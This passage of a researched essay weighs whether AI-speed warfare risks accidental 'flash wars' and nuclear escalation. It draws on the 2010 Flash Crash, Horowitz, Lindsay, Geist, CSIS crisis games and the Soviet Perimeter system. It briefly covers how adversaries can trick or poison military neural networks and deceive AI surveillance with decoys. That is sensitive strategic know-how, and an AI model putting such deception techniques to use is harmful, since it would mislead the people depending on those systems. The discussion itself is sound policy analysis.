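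Testing can't rule this out. Engineers can run their swarm against a simulated opponent, but no military will give its rival the software that controls its weapons. Altmann and Sauer argue that even someone who had both programs couldn't foresee every way they might interact. They give a harmless example from 2011, when two booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other on Amazon until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. The price took weeks to get that high, and one of the sellers eventually stepped in.

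Altmann and Sauer limit this argument to rivals that both have such weapons. Horowitz and colleagues acknowledge that no war is known to have started by accident, although accidents have often raised tensions. The case for flash war therefore relies on other fields where fast algorithms already compete, above all the stock market.

### The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share indexes, already down more than 4 percent from the previous day's close, fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces the summary of the official report by staff of the two federal market regulators. Investors were already worried about European government debt that day. The trouble began in E-Mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index.

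| Time in New York | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aims for 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume and ignores the price. |
| 2:32 to 2:41 | Other investors buy the contracts, among them high-frequency traders, whose computers trade within fractions of a second. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The high-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings. Trading volume rises, so the fund's program sells faster. The price falls by about 3 percent. |
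| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts, many of them with each other, but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls by another 1.7 percent. |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders are below 1 percent of their morning level. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software pauses E-Mini trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and soon starts to rise. |
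| About 3:00 | Most individual shares are back to normal prices. |

The E-Mini lost more than 5 percent in the four and a half minutes before the pause. The fund's program sold faster when trading was heavy, but much of that trading came from computers passing the same contracts back and forth.

The crash could happen without any program malfunctioning. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined E-Mini transactions over four days and found that high-frequency traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before. Someone who tested one of their programs on an ordinary day could easily have found nothing wrong.

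The five-second pause was itself automatic. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the exchange's software stops trading when a cascade of waiting orders would push the price outside a set range, which for the E-Mini was six index points in either direction. During the pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completed no trades. The pressure to sell eased and more buyers appeared. The exchange then reopened with an auction like the one that starts each trading day.

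A pause in trading of one futures contract on one exchange helped stop the crash. The market-wide circuit breakers never went off, although Altmann and Sauer credit circuit breakers established by the authorities with stopping it. Trading firms' own automatic pauses made matters worse. As prices plunged, many firms' systems stopped so that staff could check what was happening. With so many buyers gone at once, some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Some firms switched to manual trading, but their staff couldn't keep up with nearly ten times the usual volume. Regulators later approved a common rule to halt trading in a large company's shares for five minutes across all US markets when the price moves 10 percent within five minutes.

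### Where a war would differ from a market

A stock exchange can halt trading for everyone at once, so no trader has to trust a rival to stop too. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre notes that markets have a regulator who can force competitors to cooperate, while states would have to arrange any restraint themselves. A military that paused its own systems while its rival's kept running might only become an easier target.

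Investors in 2010 also still thought most shares were worth about what they had been at 2:30, and they bought once they had time to look. That evening, the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. Nobody can cancel the sinking of a ship, and the country that lost it has a new reason to fight. Even in a market, a short pause may not help when the bad news is real. An advisory committee thought five seconds could be too short if a big news event was moving prices, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a trade-press report.

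In other ways, the comparison exaggerates the danger. A trade takes effect as soon as the computers match two orders, but ships, aircraft and missiles have to travel, and launchers run out of ammunition. A flash war is easiest to imagine between swarms already within range of each other or inside computer networks, where there is little or no travel time. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that AI can already act faster than human defenders in cyberwarfare.

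A slower runaway could still overwhelm human supervisors. The worst of the 2010 crash lasted more than four minutes, long enough for traders to see that prices were collapsing but not to work out why. Several told regulators they had feared some catastrophe they hadn't yet heard about. Officers who saw several of their ships come under fire in four minutes would probably fear a wider catastrophe too.

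### Less time for signals and second thoughts

Several Cold War false alarms ended safely because somebody had time to doubt them. Altmann and Sauer mention alarms caused by sunlight reflecting off clouds and by training tapes that someone had accidentally fed into an early-warning system. Even missiles would have taken minutes to arrive, so officers could check a warning against other evidence. After the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow also had a hotline.

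A weapon that fires within a second of a warning leaves no time for a person to check it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two automated forces face each other for ten days, and that each has a 1-in-1,000 chance every hour of mistaking something harmless for an attack. The chance that at least one of them fires by mistake is 38 percent. If people on each side reviewed every warning and caught 95 percent of the mistakes, that chance would fall to a little over 2 percent. The reviewers would need time and some evidence from a source other than the sensor that gave the warning, but they wouldn't need exceptional judgment.

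High speed could also make a war harder to stop. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre describes military forces that act faster than their political leaders can decide. A president might order a one-hour ceasefire to show restraint, but automated units might keep shooting. The rival would struggle to tell whether the president had lied or lost control, and might not believe the next offer.

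Governments might try to gain time by using AI to predict an attack. In the interview with Rodriguez, Scharre gives the cautionary example of VRYAN, a 1980s Soviet system that estimated the likelihood of a surprise American attack from indicators such as the amount of blood in American blood banks. The KGB rewarded its agents for sending in reports, so they filled the system with worthless information. A modern version might have better data, but its engineers would still have no good way to measure its accuracy because there have been so few real attacks to test it on.

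### From a fast conventional war to nuclear weapons

Automated conventional forces can make a state fear for its nuclear weapons before anyone has used one. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that software might sort surveillance data fast enough to help find mobile missile launchers, and that uncrewed vessels might follow submarines. They doubt that AI would greatly improve a state's chances of destroying a rival's nuclear forces, since the state would have to track all the launchers at once. But they think rivals might well believe that AI had made this possible even if it hadn't. Johnson similarly holds in *Artificial Intelligence* that the effect on stability will depend as much on what states think AI can do as on what it can do.

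Altmann and Sauer add that swarms could attack the antennas, sensors and air intakes that nuclear forces need. An attacker might have little hope of disarming its rival this way, but the possibility would make the rival more nervous. A strike meant only to blind air defenses could also look like the start of a nuclear attack, and a nuclear response to it would be inadvertent escalation.

A government with these fears might turn to launch on warning or pre-delegation. According to NTI, Horowitz warned that fear of a quick defeat could even lead nuclear states to automate a first strike. Horowitz and colleagues expected that the states least sure they could retaliate would be the most willing to accept such risks.

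They also considered uncrewed aircraft that patrol with nuclear weapons. Control over the start of a nuclear war would then depend on a radio link and the aircraft's software. A slow weapon can also limit leaders' options. At its reported top speed, Russia's Poseidon nuclear torpedo would take more than a day and a half to reach New York from the Denmark Strait. If Russia couldn't recall it, the two governments might be negotiating an end to the war while the torpedo was still on its way.

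These nuclear dangers depend heavily on how vulnerable a state's weapons are, or seem to be. By 2026, Horowitz had concluded that AI's effect on strategic stability would fundamentally depend on second-strike capabilities.

### Why each side might remove its human gate

Scharre doesn't think military AI competition is an arms race in the usual sense. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* uses a definition that requires military spending to grow by more than 10 percent a year. AI research took only about $5 billion of a US defense budget of over $700 billion in 2020, and in late 2025 Scharre told Rodriguez that AI's share was still only about 1 percent.

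Scharre worries about a competition in speed in which neither side gains a lasting lead and both lose some control over their forces. A government can join this race because it fears what its rival may be developing. Fears about French work on poison gas helped spur Germany's own program before Germany used gas in the First World War. Soldiers on both sides suffered from gas, and neither side gained a significant military advantage.

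Altmann and Sauer expect autonomous weapons to spread easily, because autonomy is largely software, which others can copy or steal. A country that already builds remotely controlled armed drones could produce a crude autonomous version without the vast effort that nuclear weapons require. A state that removes human approval to gain an edge may therefore lose that edge quickly and face rivals that have also removed human approval.

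Haste also leads militaries to skip tests. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard that later caused a crash, killing 19 service members. If developers rushed an autonomous weapon in the same way, its first serious failure might hit a rival's forces during a crisis.

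The pressure to automate may take a long time to overcome military caution. Scharre told Rodriguez that senior American officers strongly favor keeping humans in the loop. He expects any general shift to machine-speed warfare to take decades. But he also said that militaries will ultimately adopt whatever works on the battlefield. One convincing victory by a faster, less careful force could change many officers' minds.

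### When unpredictable weapons discourage a planned attack

The argument that speed tempts leaders to attack is hard to reconcile with the argument that fast machines will surprise their owners. A leader planning a first strike needs to trust their own machines to work as intended and to have some idea of how the rival's will respond. According to Grauer, Horowitz argued in the 2019 article that speed could encourage first strikes, but that leaders could hesitate if they were unsure how their own weapons would perform or what rules the enemy's were programmed to follow.

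Both dangers can still arise in the same crisis if they involve different weapons. A commander might trust a missile salvo against fixed airfields but have no idea how two swarms would behave at close range. A government that expects a devastating attack may also prefer an unreliable first strike to waiting.

A government might even attack because it fears that the other side's machines could fire by mistake, however peaceful their owner. In Schelling's first model, though, a small risk of accident wouldn't be enough to justify a strike.

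Measures against either deliberate first strikes or accidental fights may do nothing about the other danger, or make it worse. Hidden submarines and dispersed aircraft reduce what a rival can gain from a deliberate first strike, but they don't stop two patrol drones from starting a fight. Requiring a person to approve the drones' fire would make an accidental fight less likely, but it would also give their owner more reason to fear losing them before anyone could approve a response.

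## The case that machine speed matters little or buys time

Skeptics of these dangers point out that a faster decision doesn't make a weapon travel faster. A government that decides on an invasion in a minute instead of a day still has to load its ships and sail them. The table gives rough, illustrative figures for how much time a military would save if deciding and ordering took no time.

| Operation | Deciding and ordering | Preparation and travel | Share of total time saved |
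|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion by sea | 12 hours | 20 days | 2 percent |
| Long-range bomber raid | 2 hours | 10 hours | 17 percent |
| Intercontinental missile strike | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 25 percent |
| Swarm attack at close range | 10 seconds | 2 seconds | 83 percent |
| Attack on a computer network | 10 minutes | 1 second | Over 99 percent |

In the first three rows, even perfect software would save at most a quarter of the time. In the last two, people cause most of the delay. The skeptics' case is therefore stronger for invasions and long-range strikes than for swarms and cyberattacks.

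An attacker that can deliberate in secret also gains little from deciding quickly, and is under less time pressure than the side that has to respond. Its rival gets no warning until preparations become visible or the launch begins, so a president can spend a week choosing targets without losing the advantage of surprise.

Saving a few minutes can still sometimes matter a great deal. Suppose a missile will hit an airfield 15 minutes after the first warning, and the bombers there need 8 minutes to get away. A government that takes 10 minutes to order them to leave will lose them, while one that takes 5 minutes will save them. The faster decision makes the crisis more stable because the rival has less to gain from attacking. But the rival may not be able to tell whether the bombers took off to escape or to attack.

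### Extra minutes for the person deciding

Machines can also speed up the steps around a human decision and leave the person more time to decide. Suppose incoming missiles take 30 minutes to arrive. A government needs 5 minutes to detect the launch, 10 to check it and 6 to get an order to its forces, so its leader has 9 minutes to decide. If software cuts those steps to 3, 4 and 3 minutes, the leader has 20.

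Horowitz links this to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, intuitive thinking and slower, deliberate thinking. People rely more on intuition under time pressure, so earlier detection could make a leader less likely to launch in haste on a false warning.

AI might also make the warnings more accurate. *Out of the Loop Again*, a 2025 paper on automated nuclear systems, sets out the argument that better early warning would miss fewer real attacks. A surprise attack would then be less likely to succeed, and a rival would have less reason to try one. Before anyone alerted the president, software could also compare a satellite's warning with data from other sensors, much as Petrov did by calling the radar stations.

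Leaders would still need time to question an accurate system's warnings, because real attacks are so rare. If a system raises one false alarm every ten years, and the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 each year, false alarms will outnumber real attacks by 100 to 1. If better software prevented nine out of ten false alarms, the rest would still outnumber real attacks by 10 to 1.

A government could also use the saved minutes to launch sooner. Suppose the missiles in the earlier example take only 20 minutes to arrive. Under the old process, detecting the attack, checking the warning and sending the order take 21 minutes, so the government can't launch on warning however quickly its leader decides, and has to rely on weapons that survive the attack. Under the new process these steps take 10 minutes, which leaves the leader 10 to decide and makes launch on warning possible. The software that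 gave the leader in the earlier example more time to catch a mistake therefore exposes this government to a new risk of launching on a false alarm. Rivals can also cancel out the time saved by moving their missiles closer.

A more radical way to take the pressure off leaders is to have a machine guarantee retaliation. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI to keep its deterrent credible, as *Out of the Loop Again* recounts. An enemy would then gain less by killing the president, and the president would have less reason to launch early. But if the system mistook a false alarm for an attack, there might be nobody to stop it from launching.

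### Why commanders may refuse to hand over grave decisions

In setting out the skeptical case, Horowitz notes that many warnings about nuclear AI assume militaries will act against their own interests. Militaries want weapons that work, so they have reason to avoid ones with serious safety flaws. He describes the difficulty of validating AI in critical systems as a key obstacle to the American military adopting it. Political leaders also want to control whether a conflict escalates, and a machine that fires according to preset rules takes that choice away. In 2016, when the US Air Force was developing its B-21 bomber, General Robin Rand said, "I like the man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions.

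Cold War leaders behaved similarly. Geist and Lohn (2018) write in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* that neither American nor Soviet officials wanted computers to make launch decisions. They guarded that power jealously, and automatic retaliation wouldn't have helped them manage a crisis or coerce an opponent. Late in the Cold War, Soviet leaders who feared a strike on Moscow reportedly considered a system that would launch the surviving missiles by itself, but they seem to have chosen the version of Perimeter that kept a person in the loop instead.

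Machine learning has given nuclear planners further reasons for caution. An adversary can feed a neural network specially made data that it misidentifies with high confidence, and can also corrupt its training data. In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues thought risk-averse government bureaucracies were unlikely to be among the first to use machine learning in nuclear operations.

Caution about nuclear launch doesn't necessarily extend to drones, air defense or targeting software. A 2026 article in Lawfare argued that AI isn't spreading through the military as gradually as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology", expect it to spread through the wider economy. The article cited reports that the US military had used Anthropic's AI model Claude as it began operations in Iran.

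Commanders who insist on weapons that work can still misjudge whether a weapon works. Horowitz himself expects people to trust new technology too much at first. An operator with automation bias might approve whatever the machine recommends, which would make requiring human approval of little use.

### Why war is hard to automate

Jon Lindsay, a political scientist at Georgia Tech, doubts that machines could take over most military decisions even if commanders wanted them to. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), he borrows an argument from economics. Making a decision takes data, a prediction, a judgment about which outcomes are better, and an action. AI makes the prediction easier, which makes good data and human judgment more valuable. For example, AI can forecast rain, but whether to carry an umbrella also depends on how much someone minds getting wet.

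Companies can supply both because they work within stable institutions, with shared technical standards, enforceable contracts and fairly clear goals. In war, the enemy hides or falsifies data, and allies, generals and politicians disagree about their goals. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell drew up eight conditions that make a task suitable for machine learning, and Lindsay finds most of them hard to meet in war. One is that the patterns the software learns shouldn't change quickly, but if AI speeds up fighting, its training will go out of date sooner.

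Lindsay's main historical example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Ronald Reagan's planned defense against ballistic missiles. Its supporters wanted automation because people couldn't react fast enough. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on the project and published his objections. He argued that the designers couldn't know what enemy missiles and decoys would look like in an attack, and couldn't test the system under realistic conditions. Militaries usually make software reliable by fixing it in use, and have even flown programmers to Navy ships by helicopter, but a missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for repairs.

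Lindsay therefore expects automation to work best in logistics, administration and other routine tasks. He also thinks armed forces with more AI will depend more on people, who have to supply the data, repair the systems and change their instructions when the enemy does something new. In *The More Dismal Science* (2024), he points out that earlier military revolutions, such as gunpowder and aviation, also required major changes. A military that bought fast software but kept its old staff procedures might make decisions hardly any faster.

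Lindsay's conditions are much easier to meet in a narrow tactical task than in planning a campaign. A Phalanx gun has its own radar, a clear target and a result within seconds. He accepts that automation can work on well-defined problems like this, but these are also the settings where a flash war could start. He was also writing in 2023 about AI that mainly makes predictions. Newer systems fit that description less well because they can plan and carry out long tasks.

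Parnas's objection about specifications holds up better today. Even a mathematical proof that software meets its specification is of limited use if nobody can specify how the software should behave in a war unlike any before.

Unreliable software may still reach the battlefield. Parnas complained that people who told him the missile-defense software couldn't be built still said the project should continue because it might fund good research. Lindsay sees similar incentives today for contractors and officials to oversell military AI. An oversold system could still fire quickly at the wrong target.

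### Hiding from a better search

Much of the nuclear worry about AI comes from the fear that it will find hidden missiles and submarines. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, disputes this in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, arguing that no amount of data and computing power can guarantee a complete picture of the battlefield. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin 2025), a review of the book, explains Geist's two reasons.

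Some of the data will be wrong, because sensors fail and enemies plant false reports. An analyst needs a theory of which reports to ignore, and more data of the same uncertain quality can't supply one.

The second argument comes from theoretical computer science. Software has to work out which arrangement of forces fits all the reports, and the number of possible arrangements can grow very quickly. If each site might hold either a real launcher or a decoy, 20 sites allow about a million arrangements and 40 allow about a trillion. Extra reports rule out some possibilities, but the software must also reconcile them with the rest. In the worst cases, the calculation would take far too long to be useful in a war.

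Lin notes two ways around this second problem. The worst cases may seldom arise in practice, and an approximate answer often takes far less computing. But an approximate answer is less useful to a government planning to destroy a rival's nuclear forces than to a commander looking for tanks, because a few missed launchers could destroy several cities.

The state hiding its weapons will also adapt. It knows its own forces better than the attacker does, and can test decoys and jamming against simulated attacks. Lin cites earlier examples of such adaptation. When radar exposed bombers, air forces flew them lower and used jamming and chaff, which confuses radar with false echoes. When missile defenses appeared, missile builders added multiple warheads and decoys.

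AI could also help with the hiding. In a 2019 article for War on the Rocks, Geist and Marjory Blumenthal discussed a computer-generated picture that looks like an indoor scene until the viewer notices that nothing in it is recognizable. They suggested that militaries might create the same kind of confusion on the ground with decoys, fake radio traffic and carefully arranged real equipment. Geist's book, *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, calls such systems "fog-of-war machines". According to Karadeniz's (2025) review of the book, they would combine tools such as deepfakes, false signals and radar deception.

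An attacker can use the same tools to disguise its preparations or feed false data to a warning system. A leader might then have less reason to trust an alarm, or to feel reassured when there was none. At workshops that Geist and Lohn describe, experts who focused on ways to trick AI thought the effect could be stabilizing or destabilizing.

### From finding launchers to destroying them all

An attacker that managed to track all of a rival's mobile launchers at once would still have to hit them. Horowitz points out that sending their positions to the weapons and launching a strike would take time, and the launchers could move in the meantime.

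After half an hour, a launcher that can drive at 40 kilometers an hour over open ground could be anywhere within 20 kilometers of its last known position, an area of about 1,250 square kilometers. If human approval of the strike took 10 of those 30 minutes, removing that step would shrink the area to about 560 square kilometers, which is still far too large for one conventional warhead.

The attacker also has to succeed against nearly every launcher. If a rival has 50 launchers and the attacker has an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each one, its chance of destroying them all is 8 percent, and two or three would survive on average. Even at 99 percent per launcher, the chance of destroying all 50 is about 60 percent.

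Submarines are also hard to track. Underwater drones would struggle to follow one and keep reporting its position, because they have limited power and radio travels poorly through seawater. British and Chinese missile submarines have to pass through known chokepoints, but Horowitz thinks that deploying enough sensors even there would require advances in batteries and electronics as well as AI.

Better surveillance could ease some of these problems. *AI and ISR*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites researchers who thought a moderately sized group of radar satellites could plausibly provide almost continuous coverage of most areas where mobile missiles might deploy. If weapons received updated target positions in flight, the launcher's head start would matter much less. A small arsenal would be especially exposed. Geist and Lohn write that the United States is interested in tracking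 a minor nuclear power's mobile missiles, and that Russia and China fear the same technology could eventually threaten theirs.

The attacker might not need nuclear weapons. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the opening essay of the 2026 roundtable, warns that widespread sensors, AI processing and precise conventional weapons may together put mobile nuclear forces at risk. Geist and Lohn add that a threat to use conventional weapons this way would be much more believable than a nuclear threat.

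A state may also fear a disarming strike that its rival cannot carry out, and Geist and Lohn think that a tracking system that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that works. Rivals have some reason for suspicion, since an American research project in the late 1980s tried to use AI to turn reconnaissance data into plans for B-2 bomber crews to attack Soviet mobile missiles.

Geist and Lohn think Russia invested again in large missiles in fixed silos partly because it was worried about its mobile missiles. Missiles in silos are easier to find, so Russia would be under pressure to launch them during an attack instead of waiting for it to end.

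### A crisis game with an unknown rival AI

Few people have tested how AI affects decisions in a crisis. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, ran two games in 2023, which Benjamin Jensen, Yasir Atalan and Jose Macias describe in its paper *Algorithmic Stability*. The 29 players each had at least ten years of national security experience. They advised Green, a fictional nuclear power whose ally, Orange, had a maritime dispute with a second nuclear power, Purple. Green and Purple both had a second-strike capability.

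The organizers randomly divided the players into two groups. One group received an intelligence estimate of Purple's AI capabilities, while the other knew that Purple had AI but not how extensively it used it. Everything else in the briefings was the same. Purple's moves followed a script, unknown to the players, that escalated whatever they did:

- In the first round, a crisis began, and each player chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options.
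- In the second, Purple attacked an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing four of Green's military advisers. Players chose a military response and which part of Purple's military network to target.
- In the third, Purple used conventional weapons against Green's intelligence satellites, early-warning radars and bomber bases, and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

The two groups didn't differ significantly in the kind or severity of their first responses, in the parts of Purple's network they targeted or in how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation. Both groups looked for ways to slow the crisis. Some players who knew about Purple's AI wanted to disrupt the systems that supported its decisions, partly to give people more time to respond.

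The groups did differ significantly in the third round. Players who knew about Purple's AI favored limited strikes, while those who didn't favored a stronger conventional attack. Some in the second group argued that escalating was the best way to prevent a wider war. CSIS concluded that gaps in intelligence about a rival's AI could make escalation more likely once fighting had begun, but that AI wasn't inherently escalatory.

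With only 29 players, the games could easily have missed important effects. Suppose the groups were equal in size, each player made one choice, and 30 percent of one group chose a drastic option. A standard statistical test would have had a good chance of detecting a difference only if about 80 percent or more of the other group chose it. The researchers acknowledge that they need more observations, a wider range of players and more levels of AI capability, including a rival with no AI.

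The games also varied what players knew about Purple's AI, not how fast Purple could act. To test the effect of speed, the organizers would have to give some players a faster rival or less time to respond.

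## The case that it depends on whether a state can retaliate

Both nuclear powers in the CSIS games had forces that could survive an attack. That may be one reason players in both groups tried to slow the crisis down, since a government that can retaliate after being attacked has little need to launch quickly. Horowitz (2026) uses the same idea to argue that the surer a nuclear state is that it can retaliate, the less likely it is to use AI in ways that could let a war escalate at machine speed. Warnings about fast nuclear AI could therefore be right about some countries but not others.

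Suppose, with invented numbers, that automating part of the launch process would raise one state's chance of retaliating after a surprise attack from 95 to 97 percent, and another's from 40 to 80 percent. If the software creates the same risk of accidental launch for both, the less secure state gets 20 times the benefit for that risk, so it might reasonably accept software that the other would reject.

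A state that can retaliate after a first strike can also wait for better evidence of an attack. Horowitz and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that missing a real attack does less harm to such a state. It can set its warning system to raise fewer false alarms, while a state that expects to lose its weapons in a first strike has reason to accept more false alarms to avoid missing an attack.

Some automation could make an insecure state more secure. Horowitz suggests that uncrewed aircraft or submarines on patrols lasting months might survive an attack better than crewed ones that often return to base. But nobody on board could take control after a malfunction. In 2011 a US stealth drone crashed in Iran, and the Iranian government obtained its technology. The same failure with a nuclear weapon aboard could start a crisis, even if the patrols had made the country less afraid of a first strike.

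### Three stages of trust in a technology

The danger of automation also depends on how well officers judge what the software can do. Horowitz thinks trust in a new technology often develops in three stages.

During the *automation bias period*, people overestimate the technology, so they stop checking its output and act on its mistakes. In 2003, crews of American Patriot air-defense missiles shot down two friendly aircraft after trusting a system that had misidentified the planes. During the *trust gap period*, the technology has improved, but earlier failures have made people distrust it, so they ignore it even when it is right. Union generals in the American Civil War preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles although breech-loading and repeating rifles had already matured, which probably hurt their army's performance. In the *calibrated period*, people have enough experience to trust the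 technology about as much as it deserves.

An officer in a nuclear warning center who trusts the software too much might report a false alarm as a real attack because the software rated it as certain, while one who trusts it too little might disregard the software when it correctly identifies a false alarm. Horowitz considers too much trust the greater danger. It may lead a military to cut watch officers, leaving nobody to catch a mistake, or to take more risks in a crisis because it overestimates what its surveillance can detect. A distrustful military is more likely to keep its older checks, and Horowitz even thinks a little too much distrust could be useful in missile warning.

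Not every technology follows this pattern. DVD players, for example, improved steadily, and expectations rose with them. An early accident can also turn a bureaucracy against a technology permanently.

Militaries may never reach the calibrated period in nuclear warning, because real attacks are rare. Horowitz and colleagues worried that good peacetime performance would lull leaders into trusting the system in a crisis.

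Each part of Horowitz's argument also makes the other more worrying. A state that fears a disarming strike next year can't wait for others to discover the faults in a new system, as a state confident that it could retaliate can. It is therefore more likely to adopt automation while the technology is unreliable and its officers still trust it too much.

### Technical progress, regime type and accidents

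Horowitz expects fewer accidents if AI improves very quickly, because reliable systems will arrive sooner, or very slowly, because militaries won't deploy it. He considers a moderate pace the most dangerous, because enthusiasm would lead militaries to deploy AI before researchers have solved the safety problems.

He cites a 2017 survey of AI researchers to show how much experts disagree about timing. On average, they expected AI to take about 45 years to do mathematical research by itself, with answers ranging from about 15 years to almost 85. By 2026, AI systems were already proving long-open conjectures. But a warning system would still have no real nuclear attacks to learn from, so AI could become very capable and still be unreliable at this task.

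Horowitz, like Work, suspects that autocracies will turn to automation because they distrust their own people, and he extends the argument to nuclear weapons. Autocrats often promote officers for loyalty instead of skill, and they might at first be reluctant to hand power to machines. But a machine won't join a coup or refuse an order to launch, and automation leaves fewer people between the ruler and the weapons. It could also remove the officer who, like Petrov, doubts a false alarm.

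The Soviet Union doesn't fit this pattern neatly. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Pavel Podvig (2025), a researcher on Russian nuclear forces, reconstructs Soviet procedures from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. He considers it almost certain that the general secretary, the country's leader, could not order a launch alone. Leaders who share power may distrust one another as much as they distrust their soldiers.

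Horowitz's last factor is what a government believes about accidents. *Normal accident theory* holds that some accidents are unavoidable in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly. Someone who accepts this theory may think luck prevented an accidental nuclear war during the Cold War, and that adding AI would be reckless. Someone who credits careful planning instead may think well-trained operators can manage the risk. Both views are compatible with the absence of such a war, so governments could make opposite choices based on the same history.

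### Predictions for five nuclear states

The table applies the argument to five countries. The last column shows whether each prediction is Horowitz's own or inferred from his argument and related evidence.

| State | How it sees its own position | Expected approach to automation | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Confident that it can retaliate | Little interest in AI for core nuclear tasks | His |
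| Russia | Weaker than the United States in conventional forces | Interest in uncrewed nuclear bombers and submarines | His |
| China | Worried about missing a disarming attack | AI to speed up warning, with launch decisions kept at the top | Inference |
| Pakistan | Vulnerable | Some temptation to automate | His, tentatively |
| North Korea | Very vulnerable | Stronger temptation, increased by distrust of its own officers | The temptation is his, the effect of distrust an inference |

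Horowitz's prediction of American caution fits what senior officials have said, but confidence in retaliation may not be the cause of that caution. The United States is also a democracy with strict weapons testing, and either could have the same effect. These causes are hard to separate with only nine nuclear states to compare. Lowther and McGiffin provide some support for Horowitz, since they called for automated retaliation out of fear for the credibility of the American deterrent.

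Russia is a harder case, because it has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals. Horowitz argues that a country with weaker conventional forces may have to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. President Vladimir Putin also presented the Poseidon torpedo as an answer to American missile defenses. But a torpedo can't reach inland targets, and The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, judged in 2026 that Poseidon and Russia's other new strategic weapons had proved of little practical value. The argument would be circular if the only evidence that Russia feels insecure were its interest in strange weapons, because that interest is what the insecurity is supposed to explain.

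Horowitz says little about how China will automate. In an endnote, he suggests that Leninist regimes are less inclined to set rival military organizations against each other, and so would be even more drawn to centralizing control through AI. Horowitz and colleagues reported in 2019 that American officials worried most about false alarms, while Chinese officials worried more about missing a real attack. China was investing in AI decision aids partly for that reason. It therefore seems more likely that China would use AI to speed up warning and advice than to automate launch, which would also fit its stated refusal to let AI make key nuclear decisions.

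### The Soviet Perimeter system

Perimeter is the main historical case of a state turning to machines because it feared it might be unable to retaliate. An attack on Moscow might have left many missiles intact but nobody able to order their launch. Podvig describes the Soviet procedure roughly as follows:

1. In peacetime, the forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order.
2. After a serious warning, the top leaders could send a preliminary command. This opened the channels for a launch order but did not order a launch.
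3. The General Staff then waited for confirmation, usually in the form of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
4. The leaders could then order a launch or decide against one, for example if a single explosion looked like an accident.
5. If an attack had destroyed the leadership and the General Staff's main command post, a reserve post could issue the order. Perimeter's rockets could transmit it directly to the missile silos.

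Horowitz and colleagues add details from former Soviet officers. Sensors would detect the light, radiation, ground shock and pressure of a nuclear explosion. The General Staff would then have between 15 minutes and an hour to order a halt before launch authority passed to duty officers in a bunker.

Experts disagree about whether the system could also launch without those officers. On November 13, 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles fired 40 minutes apart. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, called this a test of a system that could launch thousands of warheads automatically if the top commanders were dead. Former Soviet officials gave conflicting accounts in interviews for a study that a Pentagon contractor completed in 1995 (National Security Archive, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence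 Failure*). Some said the Soviet Union had studied or developed a "dead hand" but never deployed it, while others said a system was active but were vague about how automatic it was.

A 1985 memo by Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party department for military industry, supports the view that a person still had to decide. Podvig (2006) published part of it in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality*. Belyakov complained that a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received enough attention. He would have had little reason to complain if the system tested a few months earlier had already been fully automatic. In a comment below the post, Podvig suggested that one source of the confusion was that individual missiles could launch without their local crews. This automated the delivery of an order, but a person still had to decide to give it.

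Perimeter may have reduced the pressure to launch early. According to Horowitz and colleagues, former officers said it was meant to reassure Soviet leaders, which would explain why the Soviets kept it secret from the Americans. A leader facing an ambiguous warning could send the preliminary command and wait, knowing that the country could retaliate even if the leadership died.

Podvig doubts that Soviet leaders were under much pressure to begin with. Judging by one Soviet document, the military expected only about 15 percent of its mobile launchers to survive an attack, but thought that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. On this account, Perimeter solved the narrower problem of getting an order to weapons that would survive anyway. No Soviet leader is known to have waited in a crisis because Perimeter existed.

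The system also created a new way to launch by mistake. *False Alarms, True Dangers* (Barrett, 2016) lists a false signal from the dead hand as one of three main routes to an inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Suppose, with invented numbers, that during a crisis the sensors have a 1-in-1,000 chance of registering a nuclear explosion when there is no attack, and the reserve post has a 1-in-100 chance of losing contact with the leadership. If these failures were independent, the chance of both would be 1 in 100,000. But one accidental explosion near Moscow could cause both. If contact were lost in half the cases where the sensors registered an explosion, the chance of both would rise to 1 in 2,000.

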